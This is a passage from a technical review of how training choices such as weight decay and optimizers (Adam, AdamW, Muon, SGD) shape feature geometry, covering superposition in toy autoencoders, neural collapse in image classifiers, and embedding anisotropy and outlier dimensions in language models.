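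Narrow networks represented some features with vectors of similar length and left the others near zero, although all the features had the same statistics. Wider networks represented more features, eventually all 10,000. At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, so superposition appeared without negative decay.

Guo and colleagues explain the change by comparing two kinds of error. Dropping a feature causes an error that does not depend on the width. Keeping it causes interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with the width. The two errors are similar at a critical width of about

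E log(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. This gives 265 for their main experiment, up to a constant factor. Above the critical width, keeping every feature gives the lower loss. When frequencies are unequal, the critical width is higher and the rarest features are the last to gain a vector.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for vectors that are fixed in advance. If the vectors have low coherence and a nearly flat spectrum, a ReLU decoder can identify randomly chosen active features with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most on the order of m/log n.

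For equally common features in Liu and colleagues' sweep, the critical-width formula gives about 7, below every width they tested. The formula is meant for cases with many active features, so it is only a rough guide to a sweep with one active feature. Still, it suggests that the positive decay removed features the same networks would have kept without it, and that the pull toward length one was not needed to keep them.

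### Features that occur together

Independent features are a poor model of language because words like "Christmas" and "December" often appear in the same passage. Elhage and colleagues ran a few small experiments with correlated features. Features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there was not. With even less room, they merged into a single vector. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

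In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on word occurrences in a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the features were known but their correlations came from real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each training example recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

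Before ReLU, the output for word i is

‖w_i‖²f_i + Σ_(j≠i) (w_i·w_j)f_j + b_i,

where f_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. With independent features, the sum over other words is noise. With correlated words, it can be evidence that word i is present, in which case a positive overlap reduces the error.

In an example from Prieto and colleagues, the network reconstructed the word "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real passages containing the word, the network explained more than half of its variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of those passages. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false signal for it.

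Because of these correlations, the vectors for words with related meanings formed clusters. The vectors for the months, projected onto the two directions in which they varied most, formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often. The word counts formed the same circle, so the network's circle came from the data.

Changing only the autoencoder's width could switch the features between these shapes and the earlier polytopes. In a synthetic data set with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the features formed a circle when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. They formed opposite pairs with six to ten dimensions and were perpendicular with 12.

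Weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the hidden layer. Without decay, the word vectors formed clear clusters at a width of 200, but the clusters were weaker at a width of 800. Adding decay at 800 restored them. Prieto and colleagues also compared decay settings of 0 and 4 over a range of widths, and the clusters persisted to larger widths with decay.

This part of the evidence consists of maps made with UMAP, which places vectors with similar directions near each other but can distort the distances between groups. The maps show that weight decay affected which words were neighbours, but they do not measure how much the overlap changed. A weight decay of 4 is also far above the 0.1 common in language models.

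### Why decay favours shared directions

Prieto and colleagues explain the effect by comparing the weights that two ideal solutions need. To reconstruct n features separately, each feature vector needs a length of about one, so the total squared length is about n. If the model instead projects the data onto m dimensions, the matrix WᵀW has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature vectors, and they add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, which is m.

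With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, ‖W‖² is 10,000 for the separate vectors and 1,000 for the projection, so an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² is 5,000λ for the first and 500λ for the second. The average squared length in the projection is 0.1, so an active word contributes an average of 0.1 to its own output. Most of the remaining 0.9 has to come from other words, which is possible only if those words predict the active one.

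Projecting data onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which it varies most, leaves the smallest squared error. This can reconcile the two decay studies. Liu and colleagues' features were independent, so each principal component was a single feature, and the largest components were the most common features. Projecting onto the m largest components keeps the m most common features and drops the rest, which is close to what they observed at a decay of about 0.5. In text, the largest components combine many words that occur together, so projecting onto them gives related words similar directions.

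| Solution for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions | Squared lengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature separate | 1 for each | 10,000 |
| Only the most common features | 1 for 1,000 features, 0 for 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Correlated features share directions | 0.1 on average | 1,000 |

In both studies, weight decay discourages the crowded arrangement in which every feature has a unit vector and repels the others. With independent features, it leaves fewer vectors, which overlap less. With correlated features, words keep short vectors that overlap more with those of related words. Average overlap alone could therefore suggest that weight decay has opposite effects in the two cases.

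The argument covers only the extremes, and real solutions can mix them. In the "Beatles" example, the network used correlated words as evidence but still needed ReLU to remove false signals. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates. The comparison of norms also assumes an L2 penalty rather than AdamW's decoupled decay.

### Experiments that change the optimizer

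No study has turned up that compares the overlaps in superposition autoencoders trained with different optimizers, including Muon. The optimizer could easily matter in these models. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one polytope to another. To get clean results in two dimensions, they trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. An optimizer that tends to stop at a different polytope would change the arrangement even if the loss function stayed the same.

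Theory suggests two more effects to test. Rotating the autoencoder's hidden space changes neither the overlaps nor the outputs, but Singh's argument about rotations implies that Adam's updates, unlike Muon's, still depend on the hidden axes. Muon's updates are also equally strong across singular directions, which might flatten the spectrum of W, though a flat spectrum does not guarantee low overlap.

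The closest experiments use other kinds of models or other measurements:

- *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyses a linear classifier with a known feature matrix under idealized versions of gradient descent, Adam and Muon. It compares the classifiers when they first reach the same training loss. The features are part of the data, however, so training cannot rearrange them.
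- *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) adds a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that also reveals the digit. When the two clues disagreed, the final model trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, unlike the one trained with SGD. This shows that the optimizer can change which known feature a network uses, but it gives no angle between the two.
- *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compares SGD and Adam in 24 runs of a small sparse autoencoder. At the highest learning rate, Adam's loss was nearly 50 percent lower, yet its features were about equally useful to a simple classifier. Comparing loss alone would have suggested a difference in feature quality that the classifier did not find.

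A direct test would train the same superposition autoencoder with SGD, Adam and Muon, with and without weight decay, and compare the lengths and overlaps of the feature directions at equal loss. Until someone runs it, the toy-model evidence on weight decay applies mainly to Adam and AdamW.

### From toy models to language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same geometry in four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and the matching row of the output matrix as its direction. Although there were far more tokens than dimensions, no row had a length near zero, so they concluded that the models were in strong superposition. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, so doubling the width roughly halves it. The data were too noisy to fit a line.

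This result agrees with the toy model, but random directions follow the same 1/m rule, so it does not distinguish the model from simpler explanations. A shift shared by all rows, like the one Adam can produce, would also raise the average at every width and may account for some of the noise.

Liu and colleagues also found that the width-dependent part of the loss fell as m^−0.91, close to the m^−1 that the toy model predicts for strong superposition. Shi and colleagues accept this as support for an empirical connection, but point out that it does not establish why the loss falls.

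The comparison also exposes a difference in the role of weight decay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language models show strong superposition without negative decay. In their larger toy models, which had 10,240 features, an ordinary decay of 0.1 was enough to make the networks drop most features. They suggest two reasons why language models keep them all:

- Language models use softmax and cross-entropy instead of squared error. A token with a zero vector always has a score of zero, which may not be low enough to make it improbable. Its vector needs some length to have a negative dot product with the activation.
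- Language models may simply have enough room. In the toy model, about m²/2 features could have small overlaps. A width of 768 gives about 295,000, well above a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also liken their negative weight decay to nGPT's fixed vector lengths and expect both to promote superposition. The toy results support part of this analogy, because pulling vectors toward length one keeps features from disappearing. But the features do not necessarily spread out evenly. Rare features could still crowd together in the toy models, and nGPT's token embeddings formed clusters.

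Researchers cannot use toy models to learn which features a real network has, because they choose the toy models' features in advance. This choice affects the results, since independent and correlated features led to different arrangements in the studies of decay. Language models may also contain features that do not fit the toy models' design. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts occupy several dimensions or vary along curves.

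The autoencoders only have to reproduce their inputs, while a language model must also compute new features from old ones, which can require much more width. Shi and colleagues review a theorem by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any selection of logical ANDs from a specified family. If few features are active at once, storing N results takes a width of order log N, but computing them with a fixed number of layers and limited precision takes a width of at least order √(N log N). Results about how networks pack stored features may therefore not apply to layers that compute new ones.

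Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a month circle in a two-layer transformer trained with AdamW, but its task was to recall which words had already appeared, and they did not compare it with a version trained without decay. They also show that similar shapes can have a different cause. A network that learned addition modulo 113 arranged the numbers in a circle even though every pair of numbers occurred together equally often. Its calculation required the sine and cosine of an angle for each number, and plotting those two values gives a circle. A circle of features in a language model therefore does not by itself show that weight decay, or even correlation in the data, caused it.

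## Experiments on thousands of image classifiers

Nobody knows a real image classifier's features in advance, so Zhao and colleagues compared optimizers by measuring class means. In this section, spread means how evenly the centred class means point in different directions. This definition doesn't cover the classifier's weight vectors, one per class, which can be spread differently from the class means.

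The sweep covered two networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, and three ten-class image datasets, MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). It compared SGD, Adam and Signum (signSGD with momentum), which use coupled weight decay, with their decoupled counterparts SGDW, AdamW and SignumW. Each combination of network, dataset and optimizer was trained with three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay values, for a total of 3,888 runs of 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. The analysis covers only the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99 percent training accuracy.

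### What the metrics measure

Zhao and colleagues track four quantities, all of which are zero in a fully collapsed network:

- NC0 is the size of the sum of the classifier's weight vectors. It is above zero if the vectors share an offset.
- NC1 compares the variation among images of the same class with the variation between class means.
- NC2 compares the dot products between centred class means with those of a simplex ETF, after scaling both tables of dot products to the same size.
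- NC3 is the distance between the matrix of weight vectors and the matrix of centred class means, after scaling both to size one. Two unrelated matrices score about 1.41.

(The paper's formulas also divide NC2 and NC3 by constants, but the reported values are too large for that, so the descriptions here leave the divisors out.)

For K equally common classes, NC2 depends only on the effective rank r of the centred class means, in the version (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴:

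NC2 = √(2 − 2√(r/(K−1)))

When the means of ten classes form a simplex, their effective rank is 9 and NC2 is 0. When they all lie on one line, their effective rank is 1 and NC2 is 1.15. A lower NC2 therefore means that the class means fill the available dimensions more evenly.

Zhao and colleagues compare each metric's value with its starting value and with the lowest values in the sweep, because no metric reaches exactly zero in a finite run and there is no agreed cut-off for collapse.

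### Coupled and decoupled decay

One comparison trained a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with all six optimizers. The last column below follows from NC2 and the formula above.

| Optimizer | Decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | Effective rank of class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 8.3 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 8.3 |
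| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 6.6 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| SignumW | Decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.0 |

In every pair, the version with coupled decay is closer to collapse on all four metrics. In the extreme case, SignumW, the class means lie almost on a single line, and the weight vectors are no better aligned with them than at the start of training.

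The table alone does not show that AdamW has a special problem, because SGDW has nearly the same NC3. Under SGD with momentum, coupled decay is stronger than decoupled decay at the same setting, so SGDW may simply have had too little. The wider sweep supports this explanation for SGDW but not for AdamW. These are the runs with the lowest NC3 for each of four optimizers, again for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST:

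| Optimizer | Decay setting | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 5 | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With suitable settings, SGDW did slightly better than SGD. AdamW's weight vectors stayed misaligned, although its sweep included decay values up to 10. Yet AdamW had the lowest NC2 of the four optimizers, which corresponds to an effective rank of 8.8 out of 9. Its lead over SGDW is negligible, but its class means were clearly at least as spread out as those of the other optimizers. Zhao and colleagues call this partial neural collapse. Their claim that AdamW prevents collapse therefore applies to the full set of properties, not to the class means alone, which came close to a simplex in this run.

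Training for 2,000 epochs did not close the gap. AdamW's NC1 and NC2 improved at some decay settings, but NC0 and NC3 barely changed. SGD without decay also remained far from collapse, with an NC2 of about 0.55 and an NC3 of about 0.7.

Coupled decay does not guarantee collapse either. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained fully connected networks with Adam and found that coupled decay of 0.0005 or more prevented collapse. That limit is a hundredth of the setting in Adam's best run above. Differences in architecture, including the lack of normalization layers in Rupa's networks, may explain part of the discrepancy. With cross-entropy alone, within-class collapse stalled for 600 epochs, although the network had classified every training image correctly since epoch 10. Rupa obtained collapse by switching to squared loss after 200 epochs.

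### Sliding from AdamW to Adam

The most direct test of coupling uses an optimizer that applies coupled and decoupled weight decay at once. Zhao and colleagues fixed the sum of the two settings at 0.0005 and gradually shifted it from decoupled to coupled, which turns AdamW into Adam. As the coupled share grew, NC0, NC2 and NC3 fell smoothly, while validation accuracy barely changed.

This experiment covers only a ResNet9 on MNIST, and keeping the total of coupled and decoupled decay fixed does not fix how much the weights shrink. At the highest learning rate in the AdamW sweep, a decoupled decay of 0.0005 would by itself shrink the weights by only about 16 percent over 200 epochs. Coupled decay can be much stronger at the same setting because Adam's rescaling magnifies it once the gradients become small. Moving between coupled and decoupled decay may therefore change the strength of decay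 as well as its form. The sweep's AdamW runs with far larger decay values partly address this concern, since their NC0 and NC3 stayed well above Adam's.

### Same loss, different geometry

Momentum also affected performance and geometry differently. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD and a coupled weight decay of 0.005, changing only the momentum. Runs with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 ended at almost the same training loss, but the run with 0.9 was considerably closer to collapse. Across all the values compared, higher momentum lowered the collapse metrics, but the highest momentum did not give the lowest loss.

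One likely reason is that momentum enlarges the cumulative effect of both the gradient and the decay term. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 makes that effect about three times as large, so the higher-momentum run behaves as if it had trained for longer. The loss can level off early while the vectors are still moving. Consistent with this explanation, momentum mattered more when decay was stronger, and without decay, lower momentum gave slightly lower values of NC1, NC2 and NC3.

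### Offset or unevenness

AdamW's high NC3 could arise because the weight vectors form a near-perfect simplex with a common offset, or because they point in the wrong directions relative to one another. NC2 uses centred class means, so it cannot detect an offset. NC3 compares those means with weight vectors that still include their offset, so it cannot distinguish the two causes.

The mixture has a simple form. Let s be the share of the weight matrix's squared size that comes from the offset, and let c be the cosine between the centred weight matrix and the class-mean matrix, with each treated as one long vector. Then

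NC3² = 2 − 2c√(1 − s).

AdamW's best NC3 score of 0.49 requires c√(1 − s) to be 0.88. This could result from perfectly aligned centred weights and an offset that makes up 23 percent of the weights' squared size, or from a cosine of 0.88 and no offset. The sign-descent theorem has perfectly aligned centred weights and, with ten classes, an offset share of 64 percent, which would give an NC3 score of 0.89.

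The NC0 values show that AdamW's weight vectors have an offset, but the results table omits the size of the weight matrix, which is needed to calculate the offset's share of the weights. Across 399 ResNet9 runs on FashionMNIST, NC0 accounted for 73 percent of the variation in NC3. That fits the offset explanation, though an offset raises both metrics by construction. Subtracting the mean weight vector before computing NC3 would separate the two causes, but Zhao and colleagues do not report that measurement.

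An offset does not fully explain the results of the six-optimizer comparison. AdamW's NC2 of 0.54 shows that its class means were also uneven. SGDW's NC3 of 0.80 must come mostly from real misalignment, because SGD can only shrink the offset left by the random starting weights.

Harun and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AdamW does lead to neural collapse, based on networks with NC3 values around 0.5. Zhao and colleagues disagree and call such values misleading. If the values come mainly from an offset, the dispute is largely about whether a shift that never changes a prediction should count against collapse. Such a shift should not count when the question is how the class means are spread.

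### Larger networks and other optimizers

ResNet9 and VGG9 are small networks, and all the data sets in the main sweep have only ten classes. Zhao and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and again found that AdamW did not reach full collapse. But that experiment used a weight decay of at most 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0003. Decay therefore shrank the weights by at most 0.00003 percent per step, so the experiment barely tests decoupled decay.

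Zhao and colleagues also report preliminary results for a six-layer vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. This type of network divides an image into patches and processes them like words in a text. Under SGD, stronger weight decay lowered the collapse metrics, as in the main sweep. Under both Adam and AdamW, NC0 rose and then fell as decay increased, while NC3 fell and then rose. The analysis included runs with training accuracy as low as 50 percent, although neural collapse occurs in networks that have almost finished fitting their data. Zhao and colleagues consider the results largely consistent with their main findings, but the contrast between Adam and AdamW is much less clear here.

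The sweep did not include Muon, Lion or SOAP (a method that runs Adam in rotated coordinates), and there appears to be no later test of the full set of collapse properties with these optimizers. The closest evidence for Muon is in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, which compares ImageNet classifiers. In a small vision transformer, the effective rank of the activations, averaged over layers, was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. Unlike NC2, this measurement uses the activations of individual images instead of class means. Variation within a class can raise it, but collapse would remove that variation, so a higher effective rank here is not evidence of stronger collapse.

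### Collapse and generalization

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse improves robustness, interpretability and generalization (performance on new data). But accuracy stayed almost constant as the optimizer shifted gradually from AdamW to Adam, which is evidence against a close link between collapse and generalization. Earlier work had already questioned that link.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes collapse on training images from collapse on new ones. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, within-class variation almost vanished on the training images but not on the test images. Enlarging the training set reduced variation on test images but increased it on training images.

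The loss of detail within classes can also hurt later tasks. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from objects, and its activations for every picture end up at one of two points. A classifier that uses those activations to distinguish ten kinds of animal and object can get at most two kinds right, or 20 percent of the pictures if all kinds are equally common. Hui and colleagues tested a milder version by training on two broad classes and then fine-tuning on the original finer ones. Checkpoints with stronger collapse did worse after fine-tuning, but they had usually trained for longer, so the comparison does not show that collapse was the cause.

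Collapse does not require meaningful labels. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which it appeared in networks trained on random labels, which contain no pattern that could generalize to new data.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, added loss terms that encouraged or discouraged tight, well-separated classes. The networks generalized equally well either way, but pushing them away from flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, delayed generalization. Han and colleagues also prove that neural collapse leads to flatness under standard assumptions, which would explain why collapse and good generalization often occur together. Their measure of collapse combines tightness within classes with distance between them, so the experiment does not test whether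 an even arrangement of class means has some benefit of its own.

In *From Geometry to Generalization* (October 2026), Kim, Song and Yun prove that the alignment of weight vectors with class means can affect accuracy. They analyse a linear classifier whose class means point in random directions, with test noise of equal strength in every direction. An optimizer that scales each class's gradient to length one ends with weight vectors that point along the class means. Adam's weight vectors instead approach the signs of the class means' coordinates, which puts them about 37 degrees from the class means on average. Muon's are also misaligned because Muon evens out the singular values of the class-mean matrix. In high dimensions, both Adam and Muon provably have lower accuracy on new examples than the optimizer that scales each class's gradient.

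Subtracting the mean weight vector removes a common offset but not this misalignment. The sign-descent theorem gives a pure offset only because it assumes a special position for the simplex relative to the coordinate axes. Orientation also affects which optimizer is more accurate. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which the class means and the noise vary by different amounts along the coordinate axes, and Adam is more accurate than the row-scaling method. If the same random rotation is applied to the class means and the noise, the row-scaling method is more accurate. Their analysis omits weight decay and keeps the features fixed, so it shows that misaligned weight vectors can reduce accuracy, but not that they do so in the networks of the sweep.

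## Measurements in language models: token embeddings and outlier dimensions

Researchers have measured three kinds of unevenness in language models. Token vectors can share an offset from the origin, a few coordinates of the activations can be far larger than the rest, and the average activations before different next tokens (the class means) can be unevenly spaced. In this section, spread means isotropy for token vectors, similar sizes across coordinates for activations, and distance between centred class means for next tokens. The strongest evidence about causes comes from interventions, in which researchers train the same model twice with one change. Measurements of finished models are weaker evidence because those models usually differ in many ways.

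### A shift shared by all token vectors

In 2019, Gao and colleagues reported that the embedding vectors of trained language models cluster on one side of the origin. In 2021, Biś and colleagues found that most of this clustering comes from a shift shared by all the vectors, which are close to isotropic once their mean is subtracted. Both findings describe models after training. Adam is a plausible cause of the shift because its unequal step sizes keep the output gradients from cancelling.

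Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with Coupled Adam, which gives all token embeddings the same step size. Every other weight still used ordinary Adam. They trained GPT-2-style models with 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, using three random seeds for each combination. They also made single runs with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters. Their isotropy score is

min Z(c) / max Z(c), with Z(c) = Σ exp(c·e_i),

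where e_i is the embedding of token i and c runs over the unit-length singular directions of the embedding matrix. A score of 1 means that Z is the same in all these directions.

| Parameters | Tokens | Isotropy, Adam | Isotropy, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 125M | 20B | 0.10 | 0.83 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M | 5B | 0.43 | 0.97 | 2.85 | 2.86 |
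| 760M | 20B | 0.28 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.50 | 0.96 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.40 | 0.82 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 52B | 0.51 | 0.86 | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Coupled Adam raised isotropy in all 13 settings, including the five not shown here, but its effect on the loss was less consistent. It lowered the loss by 0.06 for the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, but did not improve it for the 760-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion. It slightly raised the loss for the two largest models on the smaller of their two datasets. With four times as much data, it lowered their losses by 0.001 and 0.002, which is too little to mean much in single runs.

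The isotropy score mostly measures the length of the shift. If the vectors are evenly arranged around a mean of length s, Z(c) changes by a factor of e^s or e^(−s) along the mean and hardly at all in other directions, so the score is about e^(−s). In the 125-million-parameter model trained with Adam on 20 billion tokens, s was 2.14, which predicts a score of 0.12. The measured score was 0.10. The formula comes within 0.03 of the measured score in all nine of the smaller settings with ordinary Adam, which fits Biś and colleagues' finding.

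The isotropy score also depends on how long the vectors are. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised the embeddings' step size under Coupled Adam, isotropy fell as low as 0.01, although the length of the mean embedding was only 6 percent of the embeddings' average length. Across the step sizes they tried, isotropy varied from 0.97 to 0.01 while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. Training the embeddings with SGD gave higher isotropy than Coupled Adam (0.98 against 0.83) but a worse loss (3.00 against 2.97). So more isotropic embeddings do not guarantee a better model, and Coupled Adam's gains may come partly from its different step sizes.

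The benefit was clearest for word similarity. For the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between embedding cosines and human similarity ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.57. A shift shared by all embeddings pushes every cosine toward 1, so part of this improvement may come simply from removing the shift.

### Centring the output vectors

A second intervention removes the shift without changing the optimizer. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) addresses a training failure in which the output scores grow too large. Computers store large numbers less precisely, and softmax is sensitive to small differences between scores. If one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, the first token's probability is 14.2 percent. Rounding its score down to 128 lowers that probability to 9.1 percent.

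The average score over all tokens equals μ·h, where μ is the mean output vector and h is the final activation, so a large μ can make every score large. To keep μ small, the μ-centering method subtracts it from every output vector after each training step, while the μ-loss method adds a penalty proportional to ‖μ‖².

Stollenwerk and colleagues trained 420 models with 16 to 221 million parameters, using seven learning rates and six variants of the training method. They measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest models with separate input and output embeddings, the average rise was 0.412 without any countermeasure and 0.253 with weight decay. It was much smaller with the two methods that remove the shift directly, at 0.061 for μ-centering and 0.056 for μ-loss. Capping the scores worked about as well as μ-centering, with an average rise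 of 0.073.

A shared shift doesn't affect the predictions, so when the output embeddings are separate, the shift does harm mainly through rounding errors, and the added stability must come from reducing them. Coupled Adam differs because it also changes how fast each token's vector learns.

Neither intervention explains all the anisotropy in language models. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) examined activations in trained models and found more anisotropy in ByT5 and CANINE-c, which read and predict bytes or characters, than in models with ordinary tokens. A vocabulary with many rare tokens is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of anisotropic activations.

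### Why no coordinate should stand out

A transformer keeps a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which each block adds its output. In large models, a few coordinates of this vector can be many times larger than the rest. These outlier dimensions make it harder to store activations with few bits, because the available values must cover a very wide range.

Outlier dimensions are also surprising because the residual stream has the same rotation symmetry as the hidden coordinates between two weight matrices, apart from small effects in some normalization layers. If feature directions were random relative to the axes of a d-dimensional stream, each coordinate would carry about 1/√d of a feature's length, or 2.8 percent when d is 1,280.

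An outlier dimension can make activations anisotropic, but activations can also be anisotropic without one. Suppose every token's vector has a value of 100 in the same coordinate and independent values of 1 or −1 in the other 999. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. Rotating the axes can divide the shared part equally among all 1,000 coordinates, about 3.16 in each, so that none stands out, but the cosine similarity stays the same. Removing outliers by rotating the axes therefore does not spread feature directions apart.

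The usual measure of outliers is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average second power, typically after subtracting their mean. Normally distributed coordinates give 3, and a few very large ones give a much higher value. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found kurtosis far above 3 in a 200-million-parameter model. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which confirms that the large values were aligned with the axes.

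They then looked for the cause by changing the training setup:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that treats all axes alike left the outliers in place.
- Inserting one fixed rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks removed the outliers from the stream. They reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for computation.
- Giving every read and write its own random rotation nearly eliminated the outliers in both places, and the model learned just as well.

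The last two results count against rounding errors as the cause and show that transformers can learn without axis-aligned outliers. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam was responsible, since it was the strongest remaining part of training that depended on the axes, but they did not test this by replacing it.

In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam and SGD with momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, even when both models had reached the same loss. This is direct evidence that Adam can cause axis-aligned outliers, but the result is hard to repeat in large models because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

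### Running Adam in rotated coordinates

Other experiments keep Adam's adaptive steps but calculate them along different axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested SOAP, which learns how to rotate the axes during training. The paper computes kurtosis from the typical size of each coordinate across many inputs, so a value of 1 means that all coordinates are equally large.

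In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP at the same learning rate. SOAP also predicted slightly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 14.80 compared with 15.40 for AdamW. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits raised perplexity to 16.43 for SOAP and 59.0 for AdamW. Weakening AdamW's rescaling with a larger ε reduced kurtosis to 43.6. In other experiments, lower learning rates also reduced the outliers.

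Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, used a simpler method called OrthoAdam. It gives each parameter array a fixed random rotation, rotates the gradient, calculates Adam's running averages and step in the new coordinates, and rotates the step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax so that a head's weights can sum to less than 1. The table shows average kurtosis in models with about 130 million parameters; normally distributed coordinates have a kurtosis of 3.

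| Optimizer | Attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ordinary softmax | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Adam | Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary softmax | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

With both changes, kurtosis in a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model fell from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token and from 352 to 3.0 for later ones, with no loss of performance. OrthoAdam alone helped only the later tokens in the smaller GPT-2 and did not help in Llama 2.

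In shorter runs, normalization also affected kurtosis. Kurtosis was 3.0 with OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and an RMSNorm with a single learned scale. It rose to 381 when each coordinate had its own learned scale, to 188 with LayerNorm, and to 323 with ordinary softmax. With Adam, it was 140 even with softmax-1 and a single scale.

Kaul and colleagues call Adam the primary cause of outliers and regard the outliers as unrelated to the first token's dominance in attention, but their results suggest that the causes interact. A separate scale for each coordinate favors the coordinate axes even when the optimizer does not. But the symmetry argument cannot explain why ordinary softmax restored the outliers, because softmax compares positions in the text and treats all coordinates alike.

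### What normalization and attention contribute

The weights in ordinary attention must sum to 1, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. That weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. Extremely large activations at such a token are called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reviews proposed causes of both effects, including softmax and the centring and rescaling in LayerNorm.

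Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use outliers to rescale other activations. In the example with one coordinate at 100 and 999 at 1 or −1, RMSNorm divides everything by 3.3, so the ordinary coordinates shrink to about 0.3 and the outlier to about 30. A small learned scale can then shrink the outlier further. Qiu and colleagues found scales as low as 0.006 for outlier coordinates, which would reduce 30 to 0.18, so the outlier itself would contribute little.

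They tested this account by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. When they capped activations at 100 or less, training diverged. A cap of 1,000 raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing the normalization layers with a function that acts on each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73, but raised the loss to 2.216. Learned gates, which can rescale activations without outliers, worked better. With gates in the attention layers and after normalization, the largest activation was 430 and the loss was 1.951.

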